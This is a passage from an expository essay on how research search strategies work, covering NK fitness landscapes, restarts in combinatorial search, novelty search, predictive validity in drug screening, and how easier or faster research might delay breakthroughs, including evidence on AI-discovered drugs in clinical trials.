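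In the 1980s the biologist Stuart Kauffman devised a family of models, called *NK landscapes*, for studying such peaks. A design has N parts, each in one of two versions, so there are 2^N designs. Each part's contribution to the total score depends on its own version and the versions of K other parts, with a random number assigned to each combination of these versions. If K is zero, a searcher who improves each part in turn will reach the best design. If K is N − 1, changing any part changes every contribution, so designs that differ in only one part have unrelated scores.

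With K at N − 1, a design is a local peak if it beats its N neighbours, the designs that differ from it in one part. Any of these N + 1 designs is equally likely to be the best, so the chance is 1/(N + 1). Hwang, Schmiegelt and colleagues (2017), in *Universality classes of interaction structures for NK fitness landscapes*, also give the result for designs whose parts fall into separate blocks of b parts, which interact only within their block:

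**expected number of local peaks = 2^N / (b + 1)^(N/b)**

A design with 20 parts has about a million possible versions, and the number of peaks among them rises steeply with the size of the blocks:

| Parts in each block | Expected local peaks |
|---|---|
| 1 (no interaction) | 1 |
| 2 | 18 |
| 4 | 336 |
| 10 | 8,666 |
| 20 (every part interacts) | 49,932 |

Interaction between parts also shortens the climb. Without it, a searcher who starts from a random design reaches the top after about N/2 improvements, or ten for a design with 20 parts, according to *Where are Bottlenecks in NK Fitness Landscapes?* (2007). With full interaction, each improvement roughly halves the number of designs that would be better still. The climb then ends after about log₂ N improvements, or a little over four for 20 parts, according to *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics*. A laboratory that works ten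 times faster makes those four improvements and tries all 20 single changes to the final design in a tenth of the time, but it still finds that none of those changes helps.

Speed is more useful if the laboratory also tries larger changes. Testing every single-part change takes 20 tests. Adding every two-part change brings the total to 210, and adding every three-part change brings it to 1,350. A tenfold speed-up therefore lets the laboratory change roughly one more part at a time. The laboratory can also occasionally accept a change that makes the result worse, in the hope that later changes will lead to a better result than its current best.

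Knowing which parts interact can help much more. A design with two blocks of ten parts has thousands of local peaks, but a laboratory that knows where the blocks are can find the best of about a million designs in 2,048 tests, by testing all 1,024 versions of one block and then all 1,024 of the other.

Real problems are probably less rugged than the case in the bottom row of the table. Hwang and colleagues cite measurements of biological fitness showing that the model with full interaction has too many peaks. At the other extreme, Yin and Wang's model of refinement has no local peaks, because its components contribute separately. Most research presumably lies between the two.

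### A search that drifts away

Even with a single target, a searcher can go astray if the local signs are wrong more often than right. Imagine a walker on a long straight path who starts ten steps from a target. Each step goes towards it with probability 0.4 and away from it with probability 0.6. Let a be the chance that the walker ever gets one step closer than the present position. The next step may achieve this at once, with probability 0.4. Otherwise the walker is one step further away and has to gain two steps, which happens with chance a × a. So

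**a = 0.4 + 0.6a²**

This equation has two solutions, 1 and 2/3, and for a walker who tends to drift away the right one is 2/3. To reach the target, the walker has to gain a step ten times over, and the chance of that is

**(2/3)^10 ≈ 1.7%**

The formula does not include the walker's speed. After 100 steps, the walker is on average 20 steps further from the target than at the start, and a walker who is ten times faster drifts that far away in a tenth of the time.

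Extra walkers do help, because each has a separate chance. If 64 set out together, the chance that at least one ever reaches the target is 67%. A single walker can get the same benefit by returning to the start and trying again. On average it takes 1/0.017, or about 58, tries to succeed, and with enough tries success is practically certain.

Each try needs a time limit, since a walker who is drifting away never gets a signal to stop. With a limit of 200 steps, almost every walk that would ever succeed has time to do so, and the 58 tries take about 11,400 steps in all. A limit of 46 steps is better. The chance of success per try falls to 1%, so the walker needs 97 tries on average, but they take only about 4,500 steps. That is about 15 months at ten steps a day and about six weeks at 100 steps a day, so with restarts, a walker who is ten times as fast again needs only a tenth of the time.

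### When to start again

Restarting helps the walker because the prospects of a walk get worse as it goes on. A walker who hasn't arrived after 46 steps is usually further away than at the start, so a fresh try has a better chance. Restarting makes no difference if the hazard rate is constant, as in screening compounds at random, and it loses the progress made if the rate rises, as when a long calculation nears its end. It is also useless on a mistaken line of research, where every new try fails too and the laboratory should move to another line as it loses confidence in this one.

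Computer scientists have measured how much time restarts can save. Many scheduling and planning programs build a solution one choice at a time and *backtrack*, undoing earlier choices, when they hit a contradiction. Gomes, Selman and colleagues ran such a program 10,000 times on a single school timetabling problem, with slight random changes to the order of its choices (*Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, 2000). The program found a timetable within 1,000 backtracks in 80% of the runs, but in 5% it still had not found one after a million.

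The average run therefore takes at least 50,000 backtracks. A program that restarts after every 1,000 backtracks needs at most 1,250 on average. Restarting shortens the average search by a factor of at least 40, which is more than a computer ten times faster would achieve.

Running times like these have a *heavy tail*, like the Pareto distribution in Kortum's model. The chance that a run takes more than x backtracks falls roughly as x^−α, and if α is 1 or less, the average number of backtracks is infinite. In *Boosting Combinatorial Search Through Randomization*, Gomes, Selman and Kautz (1998) estimated α at 0.7 for scheduling a 12-team sports league. A real program would finish eventually, but the worst case is so long that the average is effectively infinite.

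With restarts, they cut the time for a problem of routing packages by truck and plane from 108 minutes to 95 seconds. The choice of cut-off mattered a great deal:

| Cut-off (backtracks) | Runs that succeed | Average backtracks to a solution |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.003% | 147,816 |
| 8 | 0.16% | 5,509 |
| 16 | 0.9% | 1,861 |
| 32 | 1.4% | 2,405 |
| 250 | 1.8% | 13,456 |
| 16,000 | 14% | 107,611 |
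| 128,000 | 32% | 307,550 |

At the best cut-off in the table, more than 99% of runs fail. Allowing 128,000 backtracks per run raises the success rate to a third but takes 165 times as much work per solution.

Gomes and colleagues found good cut-offs by trial and error. In 1993, Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman had already published a schedule for searchers who know nothing about the running times. The runs last 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, in any unit of time. Over these 15 runs, the searcher spends a total of eight units on each length. If the best possible strategy takes an average time T, this one takes at most about T log T, ignoring constant factors. *Faster Motion Planning via Restarts* (2025) notes that no other strategy can give a better guarantee without more information. It also gives an example in which a program for planning movements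 would probably run forever without restarts, and running 32 or 64 copies in parallel would not be a practical solution.

Most leading programs for solving logical formulas now use restarts, according to *The Potential of Restarts for ProbSAT* (2019). *Towards an Understanding of Long-Tailed Runtimes of SLS Algorithms* (2022) proves that restarts help whenever running times have a long tail. But Gomes and colleagues found no heavy tail on a puzzle about stacking blocks, and their randomised program saved only seven minutes out of 30. In *Counting-Based Search* (2014), restarts made every method slower on the Market Split Problem.

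A program can restart almost instantly, but a laboratory may have to retrain its staff or replace its equipment. Suppose that each return to the start takes the walker as long as 100 steps. The best limit then rises from 46 steps to 76, and the average search takes as long as about 12,000 steps. If the walker's steps become ten times faster but the returns don't, the search is only about 1.8 times faster, because nearly all the remaining time is spent returning to the start.

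Restarting helps less on a landscape with many peaks. Each climb from a random starting point ends on some peak, and the searcher keeps the highest. The climbs are independent draws, like the plant breeder's varieties, so ten times as many climbs bring at most two or three extra records on average.

### Rewarding novelty

As a more radical remedy, Lehman and Stanley stopped rewarding apparent progress altogether. They illustrate a misleading goal with the Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when someone tries to pull their fingers out. To escape, the person first has to push their fingers further in.

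Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tested the idea on a simulated robot that had a fixed time to get through a maze. A small neural network steered it, using six sensors for the distance to the walls and four for the direction of the goal. An evolutionary algorithm bred these networks, repeatedly copying and altering the ones with the highest scores. The experiment compared three ways of scoring:

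- **Closeness:** how near the robot finished to the goal.
- **Novelty:** how far its finishing point lay from the nearest finishing points of other current robots and of an archive of earlier ones.
- **Random:** a score unrelated to what the robot did.

The rest of the algorithm stayed the same. In both mazes, some dead ends came close to the goal, and in the hard maze a robot had to move well away from the goal before reaching it. Each method ran 40 times in each maze and tested up to 250,000 robots per run.

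| Score | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Closeness | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Random | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

(A later passage of the paper gives four successes for closeness in the hard maze, which hardly changes the comparison.)

In the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 tests on average, while the search that rewarded closeness to the goal needed about 56,000. In the hard maze, closeness was no better a guide than chance. Novelty search took about 35,000 tests when it succeeded. The closeness search failed in more than 90% of its runs, even though it could use seven times as many tests, so a faster computer would have helped it little.

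One objection to novelty search is that a large space offers endless novelty, most of it worthless. Lehman and Stanley tested this by removing two of the hard maze's walls, so that robots could wander into open space. Novelty search then solved the maze in only five runs out of 100, which is not significantly different from the two solved by rewarding closeness to the goal. A robot outside the maze could earn a high novelty score by stopping somewhere new, without learning anything about getting past walls.

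Adding more possible behaviours did not always hurt novelty search, though. In a test in the enclosed maze, the score compared 200 points along each robot's route instead of only the last one. Robots could then differ in vastly more ways, yet novelty search did about as well as before. Lehman and Stanley attribute this to their algorithm, which starts with simple networks and adds to them gradually, so it tries simple behaviours before chaotic ones.

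The definition of "different" matters more. When two robots counted as different only if they finished at different distances from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 runs out of 40. Comparing robots by where they finished worked well partly because the task was to reach a place. A laboratory could make a million new compounds and learn very little from them, so someone has to decide which differences are worth pursuing, and that takes some of the same judgement as choosing a goal.

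### Explorers and followers

Not everyone in a community needs to seek novelty if a few explorers can show the rest where to look. In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) modelled this with a landscape on which each point is a research approach and its height is the significance of what scientists would learn by using it. The scientists start without knowing the landscape. Some ignore everyone else, followers prefer approaches that others have already taken, and mavericks avoid those approaches.

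Communities of only followers did worse than communities of loners, and communities of mavericks did far better than either. In mixed communities, the mavericks led the followers to produce more. Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that a mixture is ideal in many fields.

Their own results support a different conclusion. Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, observes that if mavericks do best by themselves, everyone should be a maverick. She attributes this result to implausible choices in the model's design. In her alternative model, a community does benefit from having both explorers and scientists who develop what the explorers find, provided that scientists are flexible enough to change topics and know enough about work unlike their own.

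In *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson reject both of Weisberg and Muldoon's conclusions. They argue that deliberately seeking new approaches need not be the best strategy, and that the apparent benefit of dividing the labour came from errors. *Epistemic Landscapes Reloaded* reproduced the original results in another programming language but found that small changes to the simulated scientists' rules could change those results considerably.

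It is still plausible that explorers help followers who can see what the explorers have found and are able to move there. The models don't show that a mixture of explorers and followers generally does better than explorers alone, let alone what the proportions should be. A mixture might also make sense for other reasons, for example if exploring takes more resources or suits only some people.

AI tools can make it much easier for scientists to copy each other, since a scientist can adopt a distant colleague's methods without knowing them. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) simulates this on NK landscapes. In the model, 100 scientists each face 20 yes-or-no choices about how to do their research, and an AI tool can advise on ten of them. In each round, a scientist may copy a more successful neighbour, ask the tool, or try a change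 alone. The simplest tool advises everyone to make those ten choices the way the most successful scientist currently does.

Communities with this tool improved faster at first than communities without it, but they ended up better off only if the ten choices had little to do with the other ten and the scientists used the tool in moderation. Otherwise the advice often didn't fit a scientist's other choices, or the community settled too early on the same local peak. Scientists who could change only five of the 20 choices by themselves kept a small gain, but those who could change 15 often lost their early lead and finished worse off than without the tool.

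A tool that told each scientist which single change would most improve their own approach helped under a much wider range of conditions. It is generous to assume that the tool always picks the best change, but Fazelpour and colleagues report that a version with some errors did only slightly worse. Even perfect advice about single changes can leave a scientist on a local peak, like the chemist whose compound scored 50. A version of the tool that could recommend two changes at once did better.

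## How much is better selection worth, compared with more trials?

In the last of those simulations, the most helpful AI tool predicted which change would improve a scientist's work, and it was usually right. Real laboratories have to rely on less accurate predictions. A drug company can't give 10,000 compounds to patients, so it tests them on cells or animals and hopes that the compounds that score best will also work in people. It can improve its chances of finding an effective drug by testing more compounds or by finding a test that predicts better.

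### Validity against volume

A test's *predictive validity*, r, is the correlation between the score it gives each candidate and the candidate's true value. With r at 1 the test ranks candidates perfectly, and with r at 0 it is a lottery. Suppose that scores and true values both follow a normal distribution, measured in standard deviations from the average. Then

**true value = r × score + error**

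where the error averages zero whatever the score. If r is 0.4, a compound that scores 3 is on average only 1.2 standard deviations better than a typical compound. A company that picks the top scorer among n candidates can therefore expect

**true value of the winner = r × mₙ**

where mₙ is the average highest score among n candidates. It is about 2.51 for 100 candidates, 3.85 for 10,000 and 4.86 for a million.

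| Predictive validity | Best of 100 | Best of 10,000 | Best of 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 1.54 | 1.95 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.93 | 2.43 |
| 0.8 | 2.01 | 3.08 | 3.89 |

With 10,000 candidates, raising r from 0.4 to 0.5 improves the winner from 1.54 to 1.93. Keeping r at 0.4 and screening a million candidates gives 1.95. A small improvement in the test helps nearly as much as screening a hundred times as many candidates.

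How many extra candidates a better test is worth depends on how good the test already is. Improving it from 0.2 to 0.3 is worth as much as going from 10,000 candidates to about 150 million, while improving it from 0.8 to 0.9 is worth as much as going from 10,000 to only about 80,000. Adding candidates also helps more when the test is good, because the gain from extra candidates is multiplied by the test's accuracy. If true values have a fat tail and the test's errors don't, adding candidates is worth more than the table shows.

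Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, made this argument about drug discovery using a different measure of success. They asked what share of the candidates that pass a test are really good, meaning that they would clear some final bar such as approval by the regulator. Suppose that one candidate in 100,000 is good and that a company takes forward the top-scoring one in 10,000:

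| Test | Share taken forward | Share of those that are good |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0.4 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.18% |
| r = 0.4 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.36% |
| r = 0.4 | 1 in 1 million | 0.65% |
| r = 0.5 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.45% |

Here the better test beats a tenfold increase in screening but not a hundredfold one. Scannell and Bosley found that raising r by 0.1 beat a tenfold increase across much of the range they studied. In *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, Scannell, Bosley and colleagues add that the same improvement sometimes beats a hundredfold increase.

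One good test selects candidates better than several mediocre tests run one after another. In one of Scannell and Bosley's examples, a tenth of all candidates are good and each test passes the top tenth. A single test with a validity of 0.9 finds one good candidate for every 14 screened. Two tests at 0.7 find one for every 33, and three at 0.6 find one for every 70, because each extra test also rejects some good candidates. A second test can even make the selection worse if its results agree closely with the first test's but are only weakly related to how patients respond. Agreement between two laboratory tests is therefore weak evidence that either is valid.

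### Why new drugs became so expensive

Scannell and Bosley wanted to explain why new drugs became more expensive to develop even as the industry's tools improved. They quote a 2012 review by Scannell, Blanckley and colleagues, which reported that the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s. The cost of testing a library of compounds against a protein had fallen tenfold since the mid-1990s, and DNA sequencing had become over a billion times faster since the 1970s. Yet the inflation-adjusted cost of research and development per new drug doubled about every nine years between 1950 and 2010, a nearly 100-fold rise. The review called this trend *Eroom's law*, which is "Moore" spelled backwards, after Moore's law (the steady doubling of transistors on a chip).

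Scannell and Bosley hypothesize that the drug industry used up its best tests. A test that predicts well leads to good drugs, which eventually become cheap generics, and companies then have little reason to keep working on that disease. This happened with laboratory models of stomach acid secretion, which led to safe and effective drugs. Companies moved on to diseases without good tests, and because those diseases remain uncured, researchers keep using the bad tests. Scannell and colleagues give tumour-derived cell lines as an example of a bad test.

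Picking the best of 100 compounds using a test with a validity of 0.5 gives the same expected result as picking the best of ten million using a test with a validity of 0.24. A company that expanded its screening 100,000-fold in this way, while its tests became about half as predictive, would have gained almost nothing.

Antibiotics may be an example. Scannell and colleagues report that screens of a few hundred compounds in living animals around 1930 were more productive than screens of about ten million compounds against isolated proteins around 2000. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the later screens, because a new antibiotic in 2000 had to improve on decades of earlier ones. Hepatitis C is better evidence because the drugs came after a new test. Research on drugs that attack the virus directly was impractical until scientists could get its genetic material to copy itself reliably in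 cell cultures.

The hypothesis is hard to test, though. Only candidates that pass the early tests reach patients, so nobody can measure the correlation across all candidates. Scannell and Bosley criticise the popular explanation that researchers have already picked the "low-hanging fruit". They say it tends to be circular, because the only evidence that the remaining discoveries are harder is that productivity has fallen. Their own explanation has the same problem wherever falling productivity is the only evidence that validity fell.

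The 2012 review named four causes of the decline:

- New drugs have to beat an ever-growing stock of cheap, effective old ones.
- Regulators have become less tolerant of risk, especially since the thalidomide disaster.
- Companies added staff and money without getting more drugs in return.
- Companies overestimated how much molecular biology and mass screening would improve a drug's chances in people.

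The first two would have raised costs even if no test had got worse. The fourth is close to the argument about validity. No one has worked out how much each contributed, and all four could be true at once.

In *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, Scannell, who now runs a biotechnology company, told Lubroth that the decline ended in about 2010 and that the number of new drugs per billion dollars has been roughly flat since. Scannell and colleagues cite an analysis in which Ringel and others credit the recovery in approvals partly to genetics, which helps companies match drugs to patients and work on rare diseases with simple causes that laboratories can model well. If that is right, validity rose in some fields and productivity rose as a result.

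More recent figures show no general acceleration. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports that 79 new drugs reached patients worldwide in 2025 and that success rates in trials held steady. Total development time matched the longest of the past decade because trials and the gaps between them grew longer.

### Working down a ranked list

The formula r × mₙ describes a company that tests everything once and picks the winner. Usually a company also has to decide when to stop testing. Agrawal and colleagues built their 2023 model around this decision. A predictive model, which might be AI or a chemist's intuition, ranks compounds by their estimated chance of success. The laboratory tests them in order and stops at the first success, or when the next compound's chance of success multiplied by the value of a success is less than the cost of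 a test.

If the chances are q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on, the chance of reaching the third test is (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂). Adding up the chances of reaching each test gives the average number of tests. Suppose that a success is worth $100 million and a test costs $3 million, so a compound is worth testing if its chance is at least 3%:

| | Old ranking | Better ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Chances, from the top of the list | 10%, 8%, 6%, 4%, 2%, … | 25%, 12%, 5%, 1%, … |
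| Compounds worth testing | 4 | 3 |
| Chance that the search succeeds | 25% | 37% |
| Average number of tests | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| Expected profit | $14.8 million | $30.1 million |

The better ranking moves promising compounds to the top and shows that more of the others are hopeless, so the search becomes shorter, cheaper and more likely to succeed. Agrawal and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the better ranking makes success more likely by each point on the original list and the laboratory is willing to go as far down the list as before. A better ranking can also make more compounds worth testing, and then the average search may take longer.

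The laboratory may learn more if it next tests a compound from a part of the search space where it has little data, rather than the most promising one, because the result will improve its ranking of the other compounds.

### When the tests stay slow

Suppose each test in the example is a clinical programme that takes five years. Working down the list one compound at a time would take 17.5 years on average with the old ranking and 12 with the better one. Most companies wouldn't wait that long, so they test all the worthwhile compounds at once. They pay for every test, even if the first compound would have been enough, but get their answer in five years.

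A project takes five years to succeed or fail with either ranking, but the better ranking raises the chance of success from 25% to 37%. If the company starts a similar project after each failure, the average wait for a discovery falls from about 20 years to about 13. Producing the old ranking a month sooner would save only that month.

Faster tests change which approach is best. If a test takes a day, the laboratory can test one compound at a time, update the ranking after each result and stop at the first success. Agrawal and colleagues therefore expect laboratories to settle into running either slow tests in parallel or fast tests in sequence. Switching from parallel to sequential testing requires investing in equipment and reorganising the work, so a laboratory can get stuck with parallel testing even when sequential testing would be better. Agrawal and colleagues also argue that good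 predictions make testing capacity more valuable, and they see "self-driving" laboratories, in which robots test what an AI system proposes, as the extreme case of fast sequential testing. Such testing is realistic for many materials, but much less so for a drug's effect on patients.

### A better ranking or a longer list?

AI can raise either factor in r × mₙ. A system that invents new molecules raises mₙ by increasing n, and one that predicts more accurately which molecules will help patients raises r. Companies can easily confuse the two, because a system may predict the result of a laboratory test extremely well without predicting patients' outcomes any better than the test does.

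Suppose a laboratory test has a validity of 0.4, and an AI system trained only on its results predicts them with a correlation of 0.9. If the system's predictions contain no other information about patients, its own validity is 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.36. It is cheap to run, so the company can score a million molecules with it instead of testing 10,000 in the laboratory. The expected value of the winner rises from 1.54 to 1.75. A laboratory test with a validity of 0.5 would have given 1.93 with the original 10,000 molecules and no AI. If the original test had a validity of zero, the AI system's would be zero too. Scannell told Lubroth that an AI system trained on bad models of a disease only produces wrong answers faster.

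AI improves the ranking itself when it adds information that the existing test lacks, such as human genetics or patients' medical records. This information can help even if it is no more accurate than the test, as long as its errors are different. Averaging two scores that each have a validity of 0.4 gives a validity of about 0.53 if their errors are independent, but only 0.4 if their errors are identical. A new source of evidence as accurate as the old one can therefore be worth more than a hundredfold increase in candidates.

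Companies still have several reasons to pay for screening more compounds rather than for better tests. They can count the compounds they screen, but telling a test with a validity of 0.5 from one with a validity of 0.7 takes hundreds of candidates with known results in people. Scannell and colleagues estimate that this difference, applied to everything a large company does before human trials, could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars for each drug that enters those trials. But a company that pays for a better test may not keep the benefit, because once it publishes early trial results, its rivals learn which protein it chose and can make their own drugs against it. Academics seldom build a career on checking whether a type of diseased mouse responds to drugs as people do.

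### AI-selected drugs in clinical trials

Clinical trials give some idea of which kind of improvement AI has brought so far. Phase I trials mainly test whether a drug is safe, and Phase II trials give the first real indication of whether it works in patients. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* examined drugs from biotechnology companies built around AI and found success rates of 80–90% in Phase I and about 40% in Phase II. ProMarket reports the same rates for about two dozen molecules, apparently from the same data, and puts the historical norms at about 50% in Phase I and 40% in Phase II.

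On those figures, a company used to need five Phase I trials for each drug that got through Phase II, and now needs about three. But it still needs two and a half Phase II trials for each such drug, so AI has saved no trials at that stage.

The Phase II comparison is uncertain. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* cites the data firm PitchBook, which put the current industry average in Phase II at only 29%. That would make 40% an improvement, but PitchBook counted only ten completed trials. Even if the true rate were 29%, four or more of ten trials would succeed about a third of the time.

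IQVIA's 2026 figures, which compare AI-assisted programmes with others at companies of similar size, show the same pattern. Roland reports that the AI-assisted programmes had a 75% success rate in Phase I, well above that of comparable programmes, and a Phase II rate about equal to theirs. Too few drugs had reached the end of Phase III to compare. This sample is also small, and success rates across the industry had not changed.

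The most likely explanation is that AI has become good at choosing molecules but not yet noticeably better at choosing what they should act on. A well-designed molecule reaches its protein and does little harm elsewhere, which helps in Phase I. But it often fails in Phase II because acting on that protein doesn't help patients. In most of the programmes IQVIA examined, researchers had already picked the protein and AI designed a molecule for it, so AI was improving attempts within an existing line of research. The researchers' choice of proteins may also explain part of the Phase I advantage, if earlier drugs had already shown that some of those proteins were safe to block.

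The most advanced drugs illustrate both uses. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, blocks a protein that was already a known target. Nimbus found it by assessing more than 13,000 compounds with physics simulations and machine learning. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, about 70% of patients in its two main Phase III trials had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11–13% on placebo. *Takeda's $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head test* (Gardner, 2026) reports that it also beat an approved drug that acts on the same protein. Better selection within a good line of research should produce results like these, although Nimbus's head of research objects to calling zasocitinib an AI drug. The US regulator should decide on zasocitinib in early 2027, and as of November 2026 it had not fully approved any drug discovered with AI.

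There is much less evidence on AI's choice of targets. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a candidate for the nerve disease ALS, but it failed to get beyond an early trial, according to *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026). Rentosertib, a pill for a disease that scars the lungs, has done better so far. Generative AI supplied both the molecule and its target, a protein. One of the lead investigators said nobody had linked this protein to such scarring before. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20 on placebo. Its developer, Insilico Medicine (2026), announced in September that it had dosed the first patient in a Phase III trial, which will treat about 320 patients for a year each. The main results are due around October 2029.

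## Can easier and faster research delay a breakthrough?

If every part of a search runs ten times faster and people make the same choices as before, the discovery comes in a tenth of the time. Easier or faster research can therefore delay a breakthrough only if it changes what people choose to do, or speeds up one part of the work in a way that harms another.

The shift away from exploration also has to be large to delay a breakthrough. Suppose a research community puts 20% of its effort into untried directions, and the breakthrough lies in one of them. If the work becomes ten times faster and that share falls to 10%, the breakthrough still comes five times sooner. It comes later only if the share falls below 2%. If exploration stops completely, the community never finds the breakthrough, however fast it works.

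### Agreeing too early

In 1991 the organisation theorist James March published a model in which people who learn more slowly from their organisation end up knowing more. The model has 50 people and a reality with 30 features, each set to +1 or −1. Each person starts with a random belief, or no opinion, about each feature. The organisation has a common code, like a manual of accepted practice, which starts blank. In each period people replace their beliefs with those in the code with some probability, and the code moves towards the majority view among people whose beliefs are more accurate than it is.

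Learning stops once everyone agrees with the code, even where the code is wrong. People who adopt the code quickly give up correct beliefs before it has absorbed them. In March's model, organisations did best when people learned slowly from the code and the code learned quickly from people. The outcome depends on the balance between the two rates, so if both kinds of learning ran ten times faster, the organisation would reach the same beliefs ten times sooner.

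Nobody in this model runs experiments, so no new evidence can correct a shared mistake. The philosopher Kevin Zollman published a model in 2007 that includes them. Scientists choose between an established method with a known success rate and a new one that is slightly better. Each uses whichever method currently looks better and shares the results with some of the others. If early trials of the new method go badly by chance, everyone who hears about them returns to the old method, and nobody collects the data that would reveal the mistake.

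When scientists all see each other's results, one unlucky run can lead the whole group to give up on a new method that works. Some will keep trying it long enough to find out that it works if each hears only from two neighbours. Zollman's sparsely connected simulated groups took longer to agree, but agreed on the better method more often.

He later suggested research on stomach ulcers as a real example. In 1954 a study reported no bacteria in stomach biopsies from more than 1,000 patients, and most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the idea in the 1980s and were right.

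Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor showed in 2017 that poor communication helps only when the new method is barely better than the old one, the group is small, and each round brings little data. Chance can easily hide a small advantage. If an old treatment works for 50% of patients and a new one for 50.1%, a trial of the new one with 1,000 patients has about a 46% chance of fewer than 500 successes, which would make it look worse. If the new treatment works for 55%, that chance is less than one in a thousand.

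An experiment with people also went against the theory. Winter Mason and Duncan Watts (2012) ran 256 online games in which groups of 16 players searched a hidden landscape for the best spot, and each player could see some of the others' results. In theory, slow communication should have worked better on this kind of landscape, but the well-connected groups did better. The open programming contests that Yin and Wang studied also count against the theory.

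Early agreement therefore seems dangerous mainly where evidence is scarce and ambiguous. Faster experiments should reduce the danger because they produce more evidence. Tools that spread conclusions faster without speeding up experiments could increase it.

### Looking where the light is

A moderate success can also end a search too soon. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when researchers learn early that one option is fairly good. The name comes from the joke about someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because that is where the light is.

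In one version of their model, five researchers face five projects. Each project has a 70% chance of being worth nothing, a 10% chance of being worth 6 and a 20% chance of being worth 15. Each researcher picks a project in each of two periods, and everyone sees all the results after the first. Researchers who pick the same project each get its full value. If they know nothing beforehand, they each try a different project in the first period and all move to the best one in the second. They find a project worth 15 about 67% of the time, and each earns an average of 14.6 over the two periods.

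Now suppose everyone knows from the start that one particular project is worth 6. Choosing it twice yields 12. Someone who tries an unknown project first can expect 3.6 in the first period and 7.8 in the second, or 11.4 in total. All five therefore stay with the known project, and nobody finds one worth 15.

An explorer would lose only 0.6 on average and would raise the expected income of each of the other four by 1.8, but would get none of that gain. If the five could agree that one takes the known project while the others each try a different one, they would average 15.4. The harm comes from everyone leaving the exploring to someone else, as the laboratories do in the bandit model of Keller and colleagues, and not from the information itself. It also depends on the size of the prize. If the best projects were worth more than 16.5, exploring would raise the explorer's own expected income,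 even without an agreement.

Hoelzemann and colleagues tested the model on 180 people in Vienna, who played in groups of five. Each of five mountains hid a topaz (60% chance), a ruby (20%) or a diamond (20%), worth 1, 6 and 11 in a typical round. Some groups started with no information, while others could see what one mountain contained.

| What changed, compared with no information | Group could see a ruby | Group could see a topaz |
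|---|---|---|
| Share of hidden mountains explored | 39 points lower | No significant change |
| Chance of finding a diamond, if there was one | 56 points lower | No significant change |
| Group earnings | About 5% lower | No significant change |

The players explored more than the model predicts, since in theory nobody should explore after seeing a ruby. Their earnings also fell far less than their discoveries did, because a ruby was worth more than half as much as a diamond.

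Competition weakened the effect. When only three players could profit from the same mountain, seeing a ruby lowered the chance of finding a diamond by about 24 percentage points, and that estimate was only weakly significant. When only one player could profit, the effect disappeared because each player had to choose a different mountain.

The same paper looks for the effect in research on the genetic causes of disease. In 1982, scientists linked Tangier disease, which causes very low levels of "good" cholesterol, to the gene APOA1. The link was moderately promising and attracted further work, but the real cause was another gene, ABCA1, which researchers identified only in 1999. Early work on Gardner syndrome, a disease of the colon, produced only weak leads. Researchers searched more widely and found its cause in 1991, eight years before that of Tangier disease, although the two diseases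 had received similar numbers of publications.

To see whether this was typical, Hoelzemann and colleagues examined 5,519 diseases, using a database that scores the evidence linking each gene to each disease. They compared diseases whose best gene by 2000 was moderately promising with diseases that had only weak candidates. The first group was less likely to get a breakthrough later, by 10.5 percentage points with a delay of 1.7 years in one set of estimates, and by 16 points with a delay of 2.8 years in another. The effect was clearest for diseases that few scientists studied, with no clear effect for those that many studied.

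The delay also appeared among diseases that eventually got a breakthrough, which counts against the explanation that some of these diseases have no better gene to find. Another test relies on scientists' tendency to study genes that humans share with mice first, for convenience. It gives an estimated delay of about 16 years, which is probably far too high because the comparison group includes diseases that already had their breakthrough by 2000, and these make any other group look slow.

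A delay of 2.8 years is about 14% of the average time to a breakthrough in these data, so even a modest general speed-up would outweigh it. Hoelzemann and colleagues recommend collecting data evenly across the whole search space, as the Human Genome Project did. They think AI could either help or harm this search. AlphaFold predicts the structures of both little-studied and popular proteins, but a system trained on uneven past data may keep directing researchers to the same areas.

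### How far to venture

Easier research may also change how ambitious researchers are. *A Quest for Knowledge* (Carnehl and Schneider, 2024) models questions as points on a line, where nearby questions tend to have similar answers. The answers follow a Brownian motion, a random path on which the variance of a guess grows in proportion to the distance from the last known answer.

Suppose a researcher answers a question at a distance d beyond everything known so far. People can now also make better guesses about the questions in between, because they know the answers at both ends of the gap. A guess is worth 1 minus its variance divided by q, where q measures how much uncertainty people will accept before they prefer not to act. Adding up the value of all the guesses in the gap gives

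**value of the discovery = d − d²/(6q)**

for steps of up to 4q. A longer step covers more questions, but the guesses in the middle become worse. The best step is 3q, which is worth 1.5q.

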